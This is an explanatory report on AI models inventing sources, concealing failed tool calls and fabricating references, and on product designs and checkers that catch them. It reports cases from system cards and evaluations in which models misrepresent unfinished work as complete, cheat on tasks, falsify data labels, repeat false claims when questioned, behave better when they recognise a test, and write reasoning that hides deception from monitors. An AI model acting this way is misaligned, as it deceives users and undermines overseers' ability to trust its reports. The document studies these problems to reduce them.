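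OpenAI also tested GPT-5.5 on conversations in which users had reported factual errors. Its individual claims were 23 per cent more likely to be correct than GPT-5.4's, but the share of replies with at least one error fell by only 3 per cent, because GPT-5.5 made more claims in each reply. Leaving out uncertain claims would reduce both the share of claims that are wrong and the share of replies that contain an error.

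GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of three models that OpenAI previewed in June, improved in chat but got worse in programming. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) forecasts, again from simulated conversations, that the model would misrepresent completed work about 30 per cent less often than GPT-5.5 and conceal uncertainty 10 per cent less often. The simulation showed no calculator hacking. OpenAI used a lenient test of statistical significance and did not adjust for the number of categories, so the 10 per cent change in particular could be due to chance.

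The results were less favourable in programming work inside OpenAI. GPT-5.6 Sol more often did things that a reasonable user would strongly object to, although this remained rare, and OpenAI saw it cheat on tasks and fabricate research results. In one case it changed a draft paper to claim that it had computed and verified an equation, although its reasoning showed that it had not. When questioned, the model found that the script had simply assigned the expected value. OpenAI suspects that the increase is partly due to greater persistence. Persistence helps a model finish difficult work, but it may also lead the model to keep trying to produce an answer when a tool is broken or a source is missing, instead of reporting the failure.

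### Broken search tools in the GPT-6 models

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a test of whether a model admits that it could not search. The model receives a task that would normally require a search, but the search tool is unavailable. It fails if its final message does not acknowledge this. Another test counts misleading statements the model makes after programming tasks, including false claims about which tools it had and what it had checked.

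OpenAI published the card with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September and added GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, two cheaper models, later that month. The table shows how many times more often the older model failed when both models were set to their maximum reasoning effort.

| Newer model | Older model | Broken search tool | False statements about programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | 10 times | 4 times |
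| GPT-6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Sol | nearly 16 times | nearly 8 times |
| GPT-6 Luna | GPT-5.6 Luna | nearly 3 times | more than 3 times |

A ratio gives only an upper limit on how often the newer model fails. GPT-5.6 Sol cannot fail more than 100 per cent of the time, so the limit on the search test is 10 per cent for GPT-6 Astra, about 6 per cent for GPT-6 Sol and about a third for GPT-6 Luna. The real rates could be far lower. OpenAI had slightly changed the tests by the time it added the cheaper models, so GPT-6 Sol's better ratios may not be comparable with Astra's.

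These results also don't measure how often ChatGPT hides a failed search in ordinary use. OpenAI chose programming tasks likely to provoke dishonesty, and it ran both tests without the standard instructions its products include, which are meant to prevent this kind of deception.

Astra improved just as much in some other areas. Apollo Research tested an almost finished version in a simulated research project on the welfare of AI models. Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. It falsified nothing in 20,000 further runs where the prompt explained how inaccurate data would harm the models' welfare. But when Apollo asked about runs in which Astra had falsified labels, it sometimes repeated the false claim or withheld a correction, so asking a model whether it was honest is still an unreliable check.

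### Behaving well because it looks like a test

A model that recognises it is being tested may behave better than it would with a real user. Apollo Research found mentions of being tested in Astra's reasoning in 41.1 per cent of samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6 per cent at the maximum, compared with 27.7 per cent for GPT-5.5 at the high setting. Because Astra often recognised the tests and Apollo had little time to run them, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment.

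None of those rates comes from the broken-search test, but that test is probably easy to recognise, because asking for a search when the search tool doesn't work is a familiar way to check honesty. OpenAI built two of Astra's other tests only after training had finished, so the model could not have learned them in training. OpenAI doesn't say the same about the broken-search test.

Simulations of real work look less like tests, and they also show an improvement, though a smaller one. On 54,218 tasks based on programming work inside OpenAI, the monitor raised low- or moderate-severity flags on 13.62 per cent of Astra's replies and 19.46 per cent of GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra had fewer flags for deception and concealed uncertainty, among other categories. Its reasoning still showed awareness that it might be in a test in 9.6 per cent of these tasks, compared with 2.8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

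A monitor that reads a model's reasoning also becomes less useful if the reasoning reveals less. GPT-5.6 Sol was harder to monitor than GPT-5.5 when its tools were unreliable. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.5 often wrote plainly that it would answer as though the work had been done. GPT-5.6 Sol recognised that its tools were unavailable, but often treated the failure as temporary, considered speculative workarounds or planned to disclose it. Its final answer could still present unverified work as complete. OpenAI found that Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to write down incriminating information.

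A monitor that checks only the reasoning would miss such a case, because the reasoning looks honest even though the reply is not. OpenAI measured a fall from 4.8 to 2.1 per cent for GPT-5 by relying on reasoning that revealed deception, so the same kind of monitor might show an improvement in a newer model whose reasoning had only become less explicit. Comparing the final reply with the record of tool calls would avoid this problem.

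### Teaching honesty more broadly

Developers could reward honesty across many ordinary situations and hope that it carries over to broken tools, instead of training a model on each kind of failure. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, tested this approach at OpenAI. They wrote realistic conversations in fields such as health, law and engineering, each of which put pressure on one desirable trait, such as truthfulness, admitting uncertainty or openness to correction. In one kind of scenario, the model had to acknowledge doubt about a scientific conclusion instead of overstating it.

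The researchers mixed a small amount of this material into ordinary reinforcement learning, then compared the result with a model that had the same starting point and the same amount of computing power but none of the material. This isolates the effect of the training much better than comparing gpt-5-thinking with o3. The model trained with the material did better on 44 of 53 benchmarks, including tests of honesty and deception that the researchers had not used in training.

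Training on health conversations alone also reduced deception and reward hacking in tests unrelated to health. When the researchers left all health and science examples out of training, the model still improved on health tests. Training a model to admit uncertainty about a diagnosis might therefore also make it more likely to admit that a web page had not loaded.

The benchmarks that Jagadeesh and colleagues highlight do not specifically involve missing documents, so this last step is a guess. Many of the 53 benchmarks measure related behaviour, so the 44 improvements are not all independent evidence. OpenAI also ran the whole experiment on its own models.

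In late 2025 OpenAI worked on a different idea, training models to confess their shortcuts separately from their answers. A grader could then reward an honest confession even when the answer is poor, but would still have to compare the confession with what the model had done. ChatGPT endorsed a false confession to hacking when Paul Heaton pressed it, so rewarding every admission could teach a model to confess to things it had not done.

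### The cost of abstaining too often

A model that answered every request by saying it could not open the source would never falsely claim to have read one. It would get a perfect score on OpenAI's tests with broken tools and missing charts, where admitting the problem is always right. It would also get 100 per cent recall on AbstentionBench, because recall does not count the answerable questions that a model declines. Those scores therefore need to be read alongside results on questions that the model should answer.

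OpenAI provides some data in its results for SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, which it ran without web access. The table treats any response that was neither right nor wrong as an abstention.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Right when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 55 minus 1, or 54% | 46% | 0% | 54% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 55% | 40% | 5% | 58% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 24% |
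| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 46% |

Results for the smaller models show that a model can abstain more often and lose few right answers. For every 100 questions, gpt-5-thinking-mini gave two fewer right answers than o4-mini and 49 fewer wrong ones. A ranking by right answers alone would put o4-mini ahead. If each right answer earned a point and each wrong answer lost one, o4-mini would score −51 and gpt-5-thinking-mini −4.

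The larger model, gpt-5-thinking, changed much less. It abstained on only 5 per cent of the questions and got 40 per cent wrong, although it had learned to report a missing chart more than nine times out of ten. Learning to report missing content evidently did not teach it to abstain on most of the questions it could not answer correctly. But its share of right answers did not fall, so there is no sign here that the new training made it too cautious.

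The risk of too much caution is greatest when a model cannot easily tell whether it has the document. Suppose a grader gives one point for a good answer or a correct admission, and nothing otherwise. Let q be the probability, given what is in the context, that the document is missing. Let p be the chance of a good answer if the document is there, and g the chance that an invented answer fools the grader. Admitting that the document is missing earns q points on average, and answering earns (1 − q)p + qg. Admission therefore pays when

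q ÷ (1 − q) > p ÷ (1 − g).

If p is 0.8 and the grader is never fooled, the model gets more reward for admitting that the source is missing than for answering once q exceeds about 0.44. An error code puts q close to 1, so the model should report the failure. If the context holds a page of broken text that may or may not be the article, q could be 0.5. The model would then get more reward for saying that the article is missing, though it would be wrong half the time. If invented answers fool the grader half the time, the threshold rises to about 0.62, and a model with q at 0.5 should answer instead.

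The models that Ahmed and colleagues trained made this kind of mistake when they rejected valid images. The equivalent with documents would be asking the user to upload a file the model has already received.

Asking for missing information involves a similar trade-off. OpenAI found that GPT-5.4 asked users for context much less often than GPT-5.2 in conversations about health. Its answers were more precise when users had supplied enough information, but it did worse when something might be missing. OpenAI also tracks unnecessary requests for confirmation, which it classifies as a form of deception because a model can use them to avoid doing the work.

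OpenAI claims that GPT-6 Astra handles this better than earlier models, filling routine gaps itself and asking a question when the answer could change the outcome. A model that does this could read only the abstract of the pigeon paper and report that harbour noise slowed the birds' return, without asking for anything. If the user wanted to know by how much, the model would have to explain that the figures were behind the paywall and ask for the full text.

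## Product designs and checks that prevent or catch false sources

Even a model trained to admit that a page is missing will sometimes not admit it. Product designers can add safeguards that depend less on the model, because the software around it logs what was fetched and can copy a quotation or a bibliographic record exactly.

### Showing the user what arrived

The simplest safeguard is to show users what the software fetched, how much text each page supplied and any errors. For the invented pigeon paper, a chat window could show "Publisher's page: 210 words received" above the summary. A user would then know that the model had at most an abstract, even if the summary implied that it had read the whole paper. The display could expose that false claim because it would come from the fetching software, not from the model.

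Developers already receive some of this information. According to *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, by Delip Rao and Chris Callison-Burch, in early 2026 OpenAI's and Google's search tools supplied both the search queries and the addresses of the sources, while Anthropic's supplied the addresses but not the queries. An address alone doesn't show how much of the page the model received.

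A complete list may also be too long to help. GPT-5 consulted a median of 50 sources to write one bibliographic entry, compared with 10 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 8 for Gemini 3 Flash. Few users would inspect 50 addresses, so a display would need to highlight failed fetches and very short pages, especially for sources the answer cites.

A fetch record also can't prove that the model used a page. Rao and Callison-Burch could not tell whether a model had copied a detail from a page or written it from memory after searching, and they say no current developer interface reveals this. An answer written without a search isn't necessarily wrong, either. GPT-5 wrote 49 entries without searching, 48 of them for well-known papers, and got 85.1 per cent of the details right, compared with 81.4 per cent across all its entries. The researchers used these records for their own analysis and did not test whether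 showing them to users prevents mistakes.

### Citations tied to passages

Anthropic's developer guide *Citations* describes a feature that links statements in Claude's answers to passages in documents supplied with the request. Software first splits each document into sentences. As Claude answers, it points to the sentences it is relying on, and the software copies them from the document, adding page numbers for PDFs. Because Claude does not retype the passage, the quotation matches the text extracted from the document.

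Developers can also supply a title and background notes, which Claude receives but cannot cite. A summary guessed from the title alone should therefore have no citations, and a product could warn the user when a summary has none. The warning would sometimes be wrong, for example when Claude has read images of scanned pages, which the feature cannot cite.

Claude may also leave statements uncited even when it has the text. Anthropic warns that asking for only JSON, a format for structured data, may produce few or no citations. It advises developers who extract data to check that each value has at least one citation, because the citation feature doesn't guarantee one.

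An earlier version of Anthropic's guide guaranteed that citations would contain "valid pointers to the provided documents". This prevents a citation from pointing to a document that nobody supplied, but Claude could still name an invented paper in the text of its answer or cite a real passage that doesn't support its statement. For example, if Claude had only the pigeon abstract, it might write that noise delayed the birds by 23 per cent and cite the sentence about slower returns. The user would at least see that the cited sentence contains no percentage.

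The company's own evidence for the feature is thin. Anthropic (2025) said the feature increased recall by up to 15 per cent compared with most systems that developers had built themselves. In the same announcement, the head of Endex, a customer that makes software for financial firms, said that "source hallucinations and formatting issues" had fallen from 10 per cent to zero. The announcement does not include Endex's method of measurement, and formatting problems may account for much of the fall.

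*SelfCite* (2025), which presents a rival method for training models to cite passages, independently tested Anthropic's feature with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on five sets of questions about long documents. The cited passages were usually relevant, but they often left part of a statement unsupported. Precision, roughly the share of cited passages that bear on the statement, ranged from 81.7 to 99.7 per cent. Recall, which measures how fully the cited passages support the statements, ranged from 61.2 to 88.5 per cent.

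The feature scored 81.3 on a combined measure of precision and recall, compared with 65.6 for GPT-4o, which had only a prompt asking it to cite. The researchers first had to fix how the software split Chinese documents, because it had attached passages averaging about 800 tokens, in which a reader would struggle to find the relevant sentence. All Anthropic's active models now support the feature, and they may perform differently from the 2024 model tested here.

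### Letting software copy the reference

In a similar design for bibliographic references, the model chooses a paper and software copies its details. Szeider (2026), in *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations*, built such a system for DBLP, a database of more than six million computer-science publications.

The model searches DBLP and selects a result by its key, a short code that identifies one record. Software uses the key to fetch the record and add it to a collection. If the key is invalid or the fetch fails, the model receives an error and can try again or tell the user. At the end, the software writes all the records to a file. The authors, title, journal and DOI never pass through the model, so it cannot change them.

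Szeider tested the design on 104 vague descriptions of real papers, such as "Grassi's paper on computer virus from 2025". Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried to identify each paper and produce its reference, and Szeider ran the test three times. The table compares the design with ordinary web search and with a version in which Claude could search DBLP but wrote the references itself.

| Result | Web search only | DBLP search, model writes reference | DBLP search, software copies reference |
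|---|---|---|---|
| Fully correct | 28.2% | 47.1% | 82.7% |
| Wrong paper | 18.6% | 15.1% | 15.7% |
| Not found | 30.1% | 1.3% | 1.6% |
| Details or authors missing | 16.4% | 36.5% | 0% |
| Details wrong | 6.7% | 0% | 0% |

With web search alone, Claude sometimes replaced an unfamiliar name with a more common one, for instance changing "Ma'mon Abu Hammad" to "Manal Abu Hammad". It also invented page numbers when it could not find them. Access to DBLP stopped these errors even when Claude wrote the reference itself, but Claude often left out the DOI, volume or pages. When software copied the reference instead, it included those details too.

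The test favours DBLP, because every paper came from that database and its records served as the correct answers. A copied record counts as fully correct whenever Claude chooses the right paper, even if DBLP has a detail wrong. The design would copy an error like the false AugMix title that Xu and colleagues traced to OpenReview.

Claude also chose the wrong paper about as often with copying as with web search, usually because the description fitted several papers. Szeider suggests showing the candidates to the user, which the test did not allow.

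A design like this can prevent most fabricated and corrupted references if the product accepts only copied records. It cannot prevent a model from falsely claiming to have read a paper, or from citing a paper that doesn't support its statement, because a bibliographic record contains none of the paper's argument. A flawless reference might even make a user more confident that the model had read the paper.

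### Correcting references after drafting

Software can also compare a finished reference with a trusted record. Rao and Callison-Burch tested this on the entries their three models had written. Their tool, clibib, takes an identifier such as a DOI and returns the record the publisher deposited.

In one test, GPT-5 and Claude could call clibib while they searched the web and wrote the entry. In the other, each of the three models wrote an entry from web search alone, then software looked up the paper and gave the model the official record. The model compared the record with its entry and, if the titles matched, replaced its own details with the official ones.

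The second method worked better, raising the share of correct details from 83.6 to 91.5 per cent and the share of fully correct entries from 50.9 to 78.3 per cent. The models introduced errors into 0.8 per cent of the details that had been right, compared with 4.8 per cent under the first method. Rao and Callison-Burch conclude that a model does better when it searches and revises in separate steps.

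Their comparison does not fully isolate that effect. The models had to find each paper's identifier themselves in the first method, while the software in the second started from the address or DOI in the researchers' own data, which an ordinary user may not have. The researchers had also used clibib to collect many of the correct answers, so the test probably overstates how well clibib would perform against an independent source.

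Clibib is better at fixing details than at catching a wrong paper. Under the first method, it corrected about half of the missing details but only 18.1 per cent of the invented ones and 14.9 per cent of those taken from another paper. If the model looks up the wrong DOI, it receives an accurate record of a different work.

Under the first method, about 11 per cent of lookups found nothing (14.7 per cent for recent papers). When a lookup failed, the model kept its original entry. This was harmless in the test because every paper was real. In ordinary use, a failed lookup may be the only sign that a reference is invented, so a product should report it to the user.

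### Catching invented references

A checker can make two kinds of mistake, missing an invented reference or flagging a real one. Suppose a draft has 20 references, of which six are invented. A checker catches 90 per cent of invented references and wrongly flags 5 per cent of real ones. On average,

invented references missed = 6 × 0.10 = 0.6

real references flagged = 14 × 0.05 = 0.7.

If a checker misses an average of 0.6 of the six invented references in a draft and judges each one independently, it will catch all six only 53 per cent of the time (0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53). Nearly half of such drafts would keep at least one invented reference.

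How often a flag is correct depends on how common invented references are. In this draft, about 89 per cent of flags would be correct. In a list of 100 references with only one invention, the same checker would flag about five real references on average, and only about 15 per cent of its flags would be correct.

Existing tools can produce far more false alarms than this. In *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, Badalova and Mayr (2026) tested five of these tools on 104 references from three documents. They had checked every reference by hand and found problems in 33. The last two columns apply each tool's rates to the draft with six invented references.

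| Tool | Problems caught | Real references flagged | Invented references missed, of 6 | Real references flagged, of 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 of 33 | 36 of 71 | 0.2 | 7.1 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 of 33 | 34 of 71 | 0.4 | 6.7 |
| Hallucinator | 29 of 33 | 28 of 71 | 0.7 | 5.5 |
| HalRef | 24 of 33 | 53 of 71 | 1.6 | 10.5 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 of 33 | 20 of 71 | 2.7 | 3.9 |

RefChecker would leave almost no invented references in the draft, but the user would have to check about seven real ones by hand. HalRef flagged a slightly larger share of the real references than of the faulty ones, so its flags were no help in this test.

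Badalova and Mayr attribute the errors to incomplete records, gaps in databases and mistakes in extracting references from PDFs. A tool's intended use matters too. HalRef is designed for papers in the format of one group of language-technology conferences. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) designed HalluCiteChecker to run offline in seconds on an ordinary laptop. It searches only three databases, none of which specialises in biology, so it might well flag the pigeon paper even if it were real.

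The sample was small, and one document supplied 26 of the 33 faulty references. The 33 included real papers with wrong details, so the tools may do better or worse on outright inventions. Still, the test is more informative than one that contains only false references, because a tool that flagged everything would get a perfect score on that kind of test. *Hallucination Detector* (2026) describes a checker tested only on false references.

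### Comparing answers from several models

A product can look for invented references without a database by repeating the request. Agrawal and colleagues found in 2023 that invented references tend to change from one reply to the next, and Naser turned this into a filter for the audit of ten models. The filter keeps a reference only if several models suggest it in response to the same request.

Few titles that only one model suggested were real, but 87.4 per cent of those that two models suggested matched a publication, as did 91.8 per cent of those from three and 97 per cent of those from five or more. However, requiring three models to suggest the same title at least triples the cost of the request, and related models may repeat each other's errors. GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano shared 54 per cent of their combined titles, while most pairs of models shared 15 to 25 per cent, so agreement between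 those two is weaker evidence that a title is real than agreement between unrelated models.

The filter also removes real references that only one model recalled, and these are likely to include the obscure papers a specialist most needs. So it is better for deciding which references to check first than which to delete.

Naser's text-only classifier, which looks for suspicious patterns in the reference itself, could serve the same purpose. Naser estimates that it would cut database searches by 40 to 60 per cent. It is less reliable on references from models it was not trained on. Naser tested this by leaving one model at a time out of training. Given one unverified and one verified reference from the omitted model, the classifier rated the unverified one more suspicious 83 per cent of the time on average, but only 67 per cent of the time for Kimi K2.5.

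### Checking legal citations

Legal citations are harder to check because a lawyer may cite the right case but get the page, the quotation or the ruling wrong. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, built a test at Princeton that covers all these errors. They took 1,000 excerpts from American appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before lawyers had ChatGPT, and inserted errors into half of them. They also added 300 model-written descriptions of rulings.

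They then gave several models access to web search and CourtListener, a free database of American court decisions. The table shows how many errors of each type GPT-5 caught. The earlier results come from Liu, Stammbach and Henderson's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, a summary on Princeton's technology-policy blog.

| Error | What the checker needs | Caught, earlier results | Caught, later results |
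|---|---|---|---|
| The case does not exist | A case database | 100% | Over 80% |
| The name and citation belong to different cases | A case database | 97.1% | Over 80% |
| The page number is wrong | The decision, with page numbers | 18.2% | 52.8% |
| The quotation is altered | The decision | 82.6% | 95.2% |
| The ruling is misdescribed | The decision | 84.0% | 83.2% |

Wrong page numbers are hard to deal with partly because free databases often lack the official ones. About a fifth of the decisions the models retrieved had no page numbers or no usable text.

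Overall, GPT-5 caught 84.4 per cent of the errors in the later results, but only 40.8 per cent of its flags were correct. Claude Opus 4.8, working in Anthropic's Claude Code, caught 62.8 per cent, and 76.1 per cent of its flags were correct. About a quarter of the citations in the test had errors. Errors should be much rarer in a careful lawyer's brief, so a larger share of the flags would be false alarms.

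Models raised some false alarms because they treated a citation's absence from the database as proof that it was invented. The test included 132 correct citations that a CourtListener lookup could not find. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9 per cent of them, while GPT-5, which more often searched other sources, flagged 25 per cent. People who represent themselves in court have the same difficulty confirming such citations if they cannot use Westlaw or LexisNexis.

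Checking with GPT-5 is also slow. It took an average of 15.3 steps per excerpt, although half the excerpts contained no more than two citations, and it often repeated searches. The longest brief the researchers collected had more than 1,000 citations. But the system found over ten mistakes that human lawyers had made in the original briefs, including a citation to volume 216 of a law report instead of volume 276.

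### Why an existing source may not support the claim

An existence check looks for a record that matches a reference, but it does not compare the cited claim with the paper's text. Suppose two drafts cite Orrell and Vance (2019), one for the claim that harbour noise slowed the pigeons' return and the other for the claim that it had no effect. The check must return the same result for both because the reference is the same, although the paper cannot support both claims. Adding databases or improving title matching would not fix this.

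A checker that compares a claim with its source needs the relevant passage and has to judge whether it supports the claim. A paywall may block access to the passage, and models are unreliable at judging support. *The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)* (2026) cites a 2024 test in which a version of GPT-3.5 trained for this judgement scored only about 80 per cent. Newer models may do better, but catching mistakes such as presenting a party's announcement as a court's ruling depends on noticing small differences in wording.

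### Instructions to the model

Users can add an instruction such as "say if you cannot open it". The wording of a request can affect the result. In Naser's audit, asking for "recent" references instead of "seminal" ones raised the rate of unverified references by 12 percentage points for GPT-5-mini and 24 for Llama 4 Scout. But an explicit instruction to abstain can fail, as it did when Kalai and colleagues asked a DeepSeek model for a birthday.

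Neither experiment involved a link, so neither shows how much "say if you cannot open it" helps. The instruction is easy to add and seems most likely to work when the context contains a clear error. It is less likely to work when the fetch returns an abstract, because the page did open. "Tell me whether you have the full text" is a better request in that case, but the user still has only the model's own account. Asking for something the user can check against the original gives stronger evidence.

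### A procedure for users

1. If the product lists its sources, confirm that the document is there and look for errors. If the original is behind a paywall or the file is a scan, paste in the text or attach a readable copy.

2. Ask for one sentence, word for word, from near the end of the document. Search the original for a run of about six words from it, since line breaks can interfere with a search for the whole sentence. If the words are not there, treat the summary as a guess. If they are, the model probably received that part of the document, although it may know a famous text from memory.

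3. For each reference, try the DOI or link first, then search for the exact title. Sakai and colleagues followed this order when they checked conference papers by hand, and they did not count a search that found only the paper containing the reference. Compare the authors, journal and year with the record. A failed search in one database is a reason to try another.

4. For each claim that matters, ask for the passage that supports it, find the passage in the source and read the paragraphs around it. Check that the source is stating its own finding and not describing someone else's, and that every number in the claim appears there.
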